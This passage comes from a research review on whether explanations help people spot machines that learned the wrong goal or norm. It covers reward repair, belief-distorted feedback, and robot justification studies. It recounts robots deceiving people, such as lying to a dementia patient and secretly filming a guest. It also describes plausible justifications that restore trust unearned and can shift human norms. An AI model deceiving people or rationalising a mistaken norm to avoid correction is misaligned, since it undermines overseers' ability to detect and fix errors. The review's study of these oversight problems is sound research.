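Twenty volunteers tested the system by imagining that they worked in a warehouse and questioning a plan for it. All of them could see the alternative plans, but for ten of them the system also highlighted the differences and compared the costs. These ten asked an average of 5.1 questions, against 3.7 for the others, and their median satisfaction was 4 on a five-point scale, against 3. The published p-value is far smaller than the reported difference could give with only 20 people, so the test appears to count every questionnaire answer as a separate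 person. The researchers did not plant a fault in the plan or track how people's understanding changed.

Such a comparison would show the shopping robot's owner that going to the till takes five minutes longer and brings no benefit by the robot's measure. An attentive owner might ask why paying counts for nothing and so discover the mistake, but another might conclude that the robot had been efficient. If the owner insists on the till, the robot will go there on that trip only, because Krarup and colleagues' constraints are temporary. Their method assumes that the person and the planner have the same goal, though they acknowledge that a stated goal may not capture everything a user cares about.

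People can also be right to object when the machine's goal matches their own. In a separate test without participants, Krarup and colleagues used software to generate random questions, each of which added a constraint to the planning problem. On the harder problems, many of the resulting plans were better than the planner's original, and one took about a third less time. Planners often fail to find the best plan, so a system designed to treat every objection as a misunderstanding will sometimes justify a worse one.

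Other systems let people revise the goals themselves. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a browser tool that lets users ask why a plan lacks a property they want and learn how that property depends on others. In a first user study, these explanations appeared useful to people refining a plan step by step.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, extend the approach with language models. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. The system looks for two kinds of set:

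- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that cannot all be met, although they could be if any one of them were dropped. Here it is dinner and the match.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped needlessly. Here there are two, dinner alone or the match alone.

If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to cancel the match. Parents can also add goals in their own words. For example, a language model translates "never bring kids shopping" into the temporal-logic formula G ¬at(kid, store), which a conventional planner then uses.

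Here the person does change what the machine pursues. Fouilhé and colleagues see planning as a process that begins before people have settled what they want. On that view, a parent who cancels the match has worked out their own priorities, and it would be wrong to say the machine persuaded them. But a good choice still depends on the planner's information being correct. If the planner wrongly lists the match as lasting until nine, the parent cancels it needlessly.

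Conflict explanations could expose a missing rule too. Suppose the shopping robot has enough money for one item, and its owner asks whether it can bring home both the watch and the glasses. A robot with a rule against stealing would report a conflict, so a plain "yes" would mean something is wrong. But the owner would have to ask that question and then notice that the robot hadn't reported a conflict. In Fouilhé and colleagues' pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a feature that suggests some. People in Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment also barely reacted when an important scene was missing.

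Fouilhé and colleagues' main study used lay participants to compare the conversational system with one that used fixed templates. Both versions explained conflicts, so the study tests how best to deliver explanations rather than whether explanations lead people to find a mistaken goal.

### Repairing the learned reward

Mahmud and colleagues proposed the most direct way to use explanations to correct a goal that a machine has inferred from examples. As in their example of the car and the dogs, a tester judges the machine's explanation of a reward. If the tester rejects it, they can write out how much each feature should contribute. More realistically, the machine shows a second explanation, from another reward function that fits its data, and the tester picks the better of the two. The machine then discards reward functions that conflict with the tester's answers, and the process repeats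 until the tester accepts every explanation.

In theory this is very efficient. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the pairs of explanations are random, each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates on average. Ruling out x per cent of them takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

answers, so seven are enough to rule out 99 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues note that the pairs may not be random in practice. In their simulations, accuracy stopped improving at 64 answers for weighted sums and at 256 for neural networks.

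The researchers compared two kinds of explanation in five small test worlds. Signed explanations show whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, and by how much, while unsigned explanations show only the size of the effect. The table gives the machine's average reward in new situations (higher is better).

| Test world | No repair | Signed explanations | Unsigned explanations | Best possible |
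|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in new places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dogs and pedestrians | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava, absent from the training data | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins and enemies in new colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed explanations brought the reward close to the best possible in four of the five worlds. In the world with dogs and pedestrians, unsigned explanations made the machine much worse than no repair, because they showed that dogs matter but not whether the machine should seek them out or avoid them. A correction can therefore do harm even when every answer is right, if the explanation omits what the machine got wrong.

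The answers also came from simulated users, so all of them were right. For weighted sums, the method gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with even one answer, so a single wrong choice between two explanations rules out the one the tester wants. If a real tester chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the chance of making 64 choices without a mistake would be under 4 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, it would be 53 per cent. The version for neural networks is less sensitive to mistakes, because it weighs conflicting answers against the rest. An experiment measuring how accurately people choose between such explanations would be cheap and informative.

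*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) deals with a step before correction, helping people see what a learned reward function favours. Each explanation pairs a stretch of behaviour with an alternative from the same starting point and gives the reward for both. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer may guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The software searches for informative pairs, such as those with a large difference in reward.

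Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human viewer. They trained it on 800 pairs from a game about rescuing people from a burning building, then had it predict the rewards for new behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards. It learned much less from randomly generated pairs, so the choice of examples matters. But a person would look at only a handful of pairs, and would bring knowledge of fires and rescues that the network lacked. The network also had no standard for what the rewards should be, so it could not detect a mistake or request a correction. They call for a study with people.

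Both methods assume that there is a correct reward function for the person to recognise. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that this assumption can fail when the person is wrong about how the world works. In their example, a machine can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and can do nothing afterwards. A supervisor who mistakes each switch for the other will approve only reward functions that favour the unsafe switch.

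The example depends on rewards attaching to actions, as in the paper's formal model. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. This supports Mechergui and Sreedharan's advice to find out what outcomes people expect instead of searching for their one true reward function. Their algorithm takes the reward function a person wrote and computes which places the person would expect the machine to visit or avoid. When it can't satisfy all of these expectations in the real world, it presents the person with questions such as "Do I need to avoid this place?"

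On grids of up to 144 squares, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simpler method that asked no questions violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations per problem. Again no people took part; software supplied correct answers, and the algorithm had an exact copy of the simulated person's false beliefs. With a real supervisor, a machine would have to infer those beliefs.

### When a false belief distorts the correction

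Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), tested whether people's beliefs about the world change the feedback they give. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan a route for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid falling into holes. The goal was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned each person a picture of dry grass or ice, and then a text saying either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges.

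Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path near the edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to stop the elf and make it plan again. They never saw the elf move, so they could not check the text against its behavior, and there was no faulty machine for them to find.

The text about slippery ground moved people's feedback towards routes that stayed away from the edge. The published effects add up to a difference of about one standard deviation between the two texts, whether people had seen grass or ice. The text did not reliably affect any one of the three kinds of feedback more than the others, so a developer could not avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of choices, for example.

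Shaheen and colleagues attribute roughly half of the effect on grass, and a third on ice, to the change in how dangerous people rated the edge. These shares are less certain than the total effect, because the researchers randomised the text and not people's beliefs. Some people may have done what the text seemed to call for, although it only described the ground and did not tell them which route to choose. The two texts were also blunter than most real misunderstandings.

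The researchers did not train a machine on this feedback, but a small calculation shows what could go wrong. In their game, a player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. Suppose a short route passes three squares on the edge of a hole, and a detour takes four more steps. On stable ground, the short route is better by 4 points. Someone who believes there is a one in three chance of slipping on each edge square would expect to fall 70 per cent of the time, and would sensibly take the detour. A learning algorithm designed on the assumption that people know the ground is stable would treat this as giving up 4 points to avoid three squares. It may infer that the person dislikes edge squares by at least 1.3 points each, and then avoid edges even where everyone knows they are safe.

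True information should have the opposite effect. If people wrongly fear the edge, telling them accurately that the ground is stable would make their feedback a better guide to what they want. The danger comes from explanations that pass on the machine's own errors, such as the shopping robot's claim that the watch was already paid for.

Suppose the developers later try to repair the robot with recordings that show both bags and payments. They ask the owner to rank two trips: in one the robot walks straight out with the bagged watch, and in the other it goes to the till first. The owner wants to help but still believes the explanation, and so prefers the quicker trip. The learner uses this ranking to compare two reward functions with the choice formula given at the start. Walking straight out scores 5 points higher than going to the till under the mistaken "bagged" rule, but 95 points lower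 under the correct "bought" rule. Even with β = 0.05, which treats the owner as very unreliable, this one ranking strengthens the mistake, favouring the "bagged" rule by about 65 to 1.

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that learning methods should estimate people's beliefs along with their wishes. Feedback alone often can't separate the two, because someone who fears slipping and someone who dislikes edges choose the same detour. Watching the machine act would sometimes help, but a cautious person may stop it before seeing that their belief was wrong.

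Developers can ask people directly what they believe, as the researchers did with their question about slipping, and check the facts in an explanation against an independent source, such as a receipt. They could also collect the owner's ranking before the robot explains anything, while the owner still holds the original objection. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its prices, but not when they wrote down their own estimates first. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same precaution protects feedback about a machine's goals.

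## What the studies show about learned norms

Most of the experiments described so far had a correct answer that the researchers knew in advance: blue wins or loses, the agent wants dots or ghosts, the flat costs less than the model predicts. Questions about norms often have no such answer, so a person who checks a learned norm has less to check it against. For example, a receipt can show whether the shopping robot paid for the watch, but no similar record can settle whether the robot should have jumped the queue because its owner was waiting in the rain.

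### Why norms are a harder case than game goals

Whether a machine has learned the wrong norm is partly a factual question. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, count a rule as a social norm only if enough members of a community follow it and enough demand it of each other. By that definition, a machine can be wrong about a norm, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated learner was when it inferred that nobody may move while the river is dirty. Asking the community would expose the mistake. But nobody has specified how many people are "enough", and a community may well demand something that the robot's owner finds objectionable.

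People may also want robots to follow different norms from their own. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 people judged a human or a robot in a dilemma where sacrificing one person would save several. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot. They also blamed the robot more than the human for standing by, but less for making the sacrifice. Later work on the same dilemma suggests that the robot's appearance matters too, since only mechanical-looking robots were blamed more for standing by than for acting. A robot that learned perfectly from human conduct could therefore still learn a norm that people don't want a robot to follow.

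Exceptions to norms can also make it harder to notice that a robot has learned the wrong one. Rosero and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone. In one, a robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who died three years ago, will be home soon. People generally approved, although lying breaks a norm. They disapproved of the robots in the other two stories, a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest and a robot that complained of soreness it could not feel. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023) reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, who judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. A robot that had learned to save as many people as possible might therefore satisfy everyone for years before it faced such a case.

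When two norms conflict, a robot has to break one of them, so a visible violation is a less reliable clue than it was in Pong, where a move away from the ball was simply wrong. A robot that lies may have a mistaken norm about honesty, or it may have made an exception that most people would endorse. An observer needs to know the robot's reason to tell which.

But the reason can also mislead, because a justification presents a value to approve of as well as a description of what happened. "I left the watch because I could not pay for it" implies that people should pay for things. A listener who agrees may not ask whether the robot's learned rule is really about paying.

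### How people responded to the shopping robot

A 2019 user study by Kasenberg and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of how people respond when a robot defends its conduct by citing norms. They recruited 90 people online and lost one person's data to a technical fault. The other 89 each read five dialogues in which someone questions the shopping robot about its trip. In every version the robot had bought the glasses and left the watch behind, but it answered in one of three ways. The table shows how it answered when asked why it had not left with everything.

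| Kind of answer | What the robot replied |
|---|---|
| Stock reply | "The alternative would have broken more important rules." |
| Raw formula | The same reasons as in plain English, but with rules worded like "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing" |
| Plain English | It could have taken both, but only by leaving with glasses it had not bought, which is worse than leaving without the watch |

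The researchers wrote the stock replies by hand, and their software produced the plain-English ones. The statistics imply that each person saw only one kind of answer. People rated on five-point scales how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, how well they understood how it made decisions, and how much they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way".

| Rating | Variation between people that the kind of answer accounts for | Plain English against raw formulas | Plain English against stock replies |
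|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 25% | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Felt understanding of its decisions | 28% | Higher (p < .001) | Higher (p = .001) |
| Trust that it obeys norms | 12% | Higher (p = .004) | Not reliably higher (p = .060) |

Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that the study confirmed their hypotheses, including that plain-English answers would earn more trust than either alternative. That slightly overstates the comparison with stock replies, where the difference in trust was not significant at the usual .05 level. The difference may well be real, but the evidence is only suggestive. The paper does not report average ratings, so we can't tell whether people trusted the robot a lot or just distrusted it less.

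The reliable difference in trust is between plain English and raw formulas, and it is the more worrying one for anyone who hopes that explanations will expose mistakes. The robot had the same rules, behaved the same way and gave the same reasons in both groups, so better wording alone made people trust it more to obey norms. This is sensible up to a point, since nobody can assess a reason they can't follow. But a robot with a mistaken norm can explain itself just as fluently. Fluent answers took special software in 2019, whereas a current language model can put almost any rule into good English.

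Participants who trusted the robot more judged it more accurately, because its designers had given it sensible rules and it obeyed them. The study did not measure whether people could detect a mistake, since there was none to find and the researchers did not ask anyone to look for one. Participants also rated their own understanding instead of using it to predict what the robot would do elsewhere. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with a current system.

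The plain-English dialogue could still expose a robot that ranked its two rules the wrong way round. The robot's last answer would be that leaving without the watch is worse than leaving with unpaid glasses, and most people would presumably object to that. A stock reply about "more important rules" would hide the problem, because it fits any ranking.

Even the full dialogue has no answer for a case where the alternative would have been better, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot always acts as well as its rules allow. That assumption is reasonable for a robot with the right rules, but it means that a robot with mistaken norms can only defend what it did, because the system judges its actions by those same norms.

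### Predicting a robot's verdict from its reasons

There is better news about whether people can work out a robot's norms from a justification. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that checks plans against three moral principles:

- Deontology, in their simplified version, permits a plan if it contains no action that is bad in itself.
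- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other reachable outcome is better overall.
- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if the plan does not cause anything bad.

They illustrate these with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever and diverts it towards one. The outcome for the five scores −5 if they die and +5 if they live, and the outcome for the one scores −1 if that person dies and +1 if that person lives. Pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives −5 + 1 = −4, so utilitarianism requires the man to pull it. In a related dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path.

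| Principle | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Three hundred people read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever and a one-sentence reason for it, such as that five saved lives are better than one. Some also read its verdict on doing nothing. All participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts about the bridge. The instructions asked them to set aside their own moral views. The researchers excluded people who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30, which left 245 for analysis.

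People's predictions were consistent with the robot's principle. Those who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot much more likely to approve of pushing the man than did those who had read either of the other reasons. Adding the verdict on doing nothing made no reliable difference, perhaps because people worked it out for themselves.

The comparison between deontology and utilitarianism is especially relevant to learned norms because a mistaken norm is hard to spot when it agrees with the correct one in a familiar case and differs in a new one. Both robots approved of pulling the lever, so a person who knew only that verdict could not have told them apart. People who were also given the reason expected the robots to differ on the bridge. In Gajcin and Dusparic's game, people who had seen counterfactual explanations identified the thrifty agent about as often as they would have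 by guessing. A stated reason seems to give people much more information about what an agent will do next than a counterfactual explanation does.

But the reasons in this experiment were accurate, and most people already know the principles in some form. "Five saved lives is better than one" brings to mind a whole way of thinking, which "the item is in a bag" does not. Every group also received reasons, so the experiment can't show how well people would have predicted without them. And none of the norms were mistaken, so people only had to predict the robot's verdicts, not decide whether anything was wrong with them.

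Another problem is that participants relied on an assumption of their own. The deontological robot justified pulling a lever by saying that doing so "is not inherently bad", which gave no information about pushing people off bridges. Participants sensibly assumed that the robot would count pushing as bad. But in the system that Krarup and colleagues describe, whether pushing counts as bad depends on a separate table of values for actions, which designers could fill in wrongly or a machine could learn wrongly. A robot whose table did not mark pushing as bad would give the same justification for pulling the lever and then approve of pushing the man, which would most surprise the people who had understood its principle perfectly.

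### When a robot justifies breaking a norm

In all these cases the robot's conduct was at least defensible. Researchers have also studied what happens when a robot does something people object to and then gives a reason. In Rosero and colleagues' terms, the robot violates a standing norm, such as honesty, and cites a superseding norm, such as sparing someone pain.

Malle and Phillips state their finding in the title of a 2023 paper, *A Robot's Justifications, but Not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. Rosero and colleagues cite it as showing that justifications can reduce blame and repair trust after a robot breaks a social norm. "Explanations" has a narrower meaning there than in this report so far, covering only accounts of why the robot acted that do not cite a norm in its defence. If only justifications help, then people need to hear that the action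 served something they value before their trust is restored, and information about the robot's motives is not enough.

If a robot with good norms lied to spare a confused woman distress, people who learn this should blame it less. The danger is that a robot with a mistaken norm can appeal to shared values in the same way. A robot that has learned to put its owner's wishes above paying can truthfully report that it took the watch because its owner wanted it, and most owners think a robot should look after its owner.

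*When Robots Say No*, by Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), looks more closely at how trust recovers. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others read that it first had to help someone leave the building. This was true in both versions, but the players could not see it. The robot came back thirty seconds later, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

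| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" (19 people) | Reason given (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but by the end it had restored trust almost completely. The difference at the end was statistically significant (p = .026), though the groups were small. A longer trust questionnaire gave weaker support, with scores falling by 6.35 points without a reason and by 5.79 with one. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size.

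The recovery was deserved, since the robot had a good reason. But players had only the robot's word for this, so the same message would presumably have worked for a robot that had wandered off for no reason, a case the experiment did not include. For learned norms, a person in the players' position would have to judge both whether rescuing people should come before fighting fires, which nearly everyone would accept, and whether anyone needed rescuing. People who agree with the first may see less need to check the second.

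Other results suggest that explanations do not persuade people so easily. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021) tested a robot that explained morally ambiguous behaviour as either good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how moral or trustworthy they found it. When the robot was in the room, the effects were still small. In one type of case, people held it less responsible if it presented its behaviour as normal. Their trust did not depend on which explanation it gave, although people who would have explained the behaviour differently preferred to keep further away from it.

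This is hard to reconcile with Malle and Phillips, unless the details matter a lot. A justification may work when it names a specific norm that outweighs the one the robot broke, but not when it vaguely claims that the robot did the good or normal thing. Ambiguous conduct may also give people less to forgive than a clear violation does. No study has directly tested either possibility.

People also reject reasons that don't make sense. In an experiment that Vonasch co-authored, a human or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, and justified this strangely generous offer by saying it had already eaten cookies with friends, which was implausible coming from a robot. People who found the reason implausible suspected more hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and were less likely to accept. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants to justify the robots' deceptions themselves,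 many would not. For the robot that complained of soreness, 45 people offered a justification and 38 would not. Participants justified the secret filming least often, and 85 per cent of those who read about it thought someone besides the robot was being deceptive.

So people do not accept every reason, and absurd or self-serving ones may even make them more suspicious. But a mistaken norm will seldom sound absurd. A machine learns it because it fits examples of people behaving acceptably, and a rule that fits acceptable behaviour can usually be given an acceptable reason.

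### When the machine shifts the standard

People check a machine's learned norm by comparing it with their own. If dealing with the machine changes their norms, the comparison can fail even when they understand the machine perfectly. Something like this may happen without any justification or attempt to persuade.

*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) traces this weakening to clarifying questions. Robots that take spoken orders often ask which object a person means, and some ask before checking whether the order is acceptable. If told to punch Sean, such a robot might ask which Sean. It may still refuse after getting an answer, but the question makes it sound willing to comply.

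Fifty-eight people watched videos of a real robot in a laboratory where one of two computers was running an experiment. They rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Half then saw a man ask the robot to knock over "the computer" and the robot ask whether he meant the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange, but about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered the questions again.

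At the start, participants clearly thought it was wrong to knock over a computer, with an average permissibility rating between 1.8 and 2.6. After the exchange about knocking one over, their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the other group, and their estimates of what the robot considered permissible rose by about the same amount. The robot had not touched anything, and all the participants had read beforehand that robots should not intentionally damage other people's property.

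Jackson and Williams point out that the man's request could have caused this change, since no group heard the request without the robot's question. Hearing twice about knocking over computers could also have made the idea seem less shocking. It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed, because some participants may have kept the same norm but concluded that these particular computers were broken or unimportant. The researchers measured ratings rather than behaviour, and only a few seconds later, so they do not know how long the effect lasts.

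The effect would interfere with detection under either interpretation. Suppose the shopping robot asks its owner, "Should I leave without paying for the watch or the glasses?" An owner who concludes that the shop must be giving things away will not report a fault, and an owner whose honesty the question has weakened may not report one either.

Moral advice is a more obvious way for machines to influence people's norms. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, had 555 people read about a mine repairman who must decide whether to divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, who recommends one course or the other without giving a reason. Participants judged the assistant but received no advice themselves, so the study can't show whether advice would have changed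 their minds.

| Average rating | Human, divert | Human, don't divert | Robot, divert | Robot, don't divert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame (0 to 10) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Trust in its ability and reliability (0 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Robots received more blame overall, but this may be overstated because Starr and colleagues excluded the 39 per cent of people in the robot groups who thought that blaming a robot made no sense. Those people would probably have given the robot little or no blame.

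The ratings of ability are more revealing, because the story called the robot advanced and had it help work out what the train would do, whichever way it advised. Yet people rated it over a point more capable and reliable when it recommended saving the four. They seem to have judged its skill partly by its values. This habit could help people notice a mistaken norm if the norm produces a verdict they dislike. When they like the verdicts, it would lead them to credit the robot with an ability it has not shown. That could happen with the shopping robot that learned "bagged", which makes agreeable decisions in every shop where the cashiers do the bagging.

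### The test that is missing

A literature search found no experiment in which a machine learned a mistaken norm from examples, people saw the justifications that followed from it, and researchers counted how many people noticed the mistake. One may still exist, since researchers in robotics, law and psychology describe similar work in very different words. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design.

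| Study | Machine learned the norm | Norm was mistaken | People saw a justification | Researchers counted rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues, shopping robot | No | No | Yes | No |
| Krarup and colleagues, moral dilemmas | No | No | Yes | No |
| Webb and colleagues, firefighting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, bail model | Yes | Yes | No, a list of rules | Yes |

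The bail experiment comes closest to testing whether people notice that a model has learned the wrong norm. Nearly all the law students who saw the model's actual rules rejected it. This suggests that people notice when a learned rule breaks a norm they hold firmly, if they can see the rule and have recently thought about the norm. But the students saw the rules for a whole model rather than a justification of one decision. A justification usually cites whatever makes the decision look right, so it may be more like the summaries that left out race and gender than the list of actual rules.

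### Which earlier findings apply to norms

The results on reading rules probably apply to learned norms with little change. The errors people made with temporal logic, such as assuming an "always" that is not there, would make them miss mistakes in a norm as easily as in a plan for capture the flag. Validating a norm should be harder than validating a plan. Participants in capture the flag only had to work out whether blue could lose, while someone validating "never lie" also has to think of the woman with Alzheimer's disease and decide what they want the robot to tell her.

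The results on overreliance are less certain to apply. When a violation is clear, people can easily check the machine against their own norms, and easy checking reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. People don't have that easy check in a dilemma, or when the violation depends on a fact they can't see.

Detection also becomes harder to measure. Suppose a robot has learned that it may borrow tools without asking. All 100 people asked about this norm understand it exactly, and 70 reject it. The robot then argues that good neighbours share, and 15 of the 70 come to agree. The rejection rate drops from 70 to 55 per cent, although everyone understands the robot as well as before. Sensitivity and response criterion can't account for this, because calculating them requires a fixed answer about which norms are mistaken.

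Whether those 15 people were misled is a moral question. People sometimes improve their norms after hearing a good argument, so it would be odd to count every change of mind as a failure of oversight. But if the robot's norm came from misreading its examples, its argument is a rationalisation of that mistake. A researcher could at least separate the two effects by asking people what they think about borrowing before and after the robot speaks, much as Jackson and Williams did with the computers.

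Finally, norms may be easier to correct than reward functions, because people are used to telling each other how to behave. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can change the shopping robot's rules in ordinary English. "You must not" adds a prohibition and "you may" removes one. Users can also try out a change by saying "suppose", ask what the robot would have done under the new rules, and then adopt the change by saying "make it so". These changes alter what the robot pursues, unlike the one-off constraints in Krarup and colleagues' planning system.

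The paper describes the system without testing it on people, and well-meant corrections could still go wrong. Users have to state exactly which norm they want removed. They can ask what the robot would do under different rules, but not in a different shop, such as one where free bags hang by the door. New norms also automatically outrank old ones. If the owner, disappointed about the watch, repeats the instruction to leave the store with everything, the robot will treat this as a new rule that matters more than not stealing, so it will buy one item and steal the other.

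Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead show how it would behave with the new norm at each possible rank, and ask the user which behavior they prefer. The disappointed owner would then choose between a robot that comes home without the watch and one that steals it, rather than having the robot's priorities change unseen.
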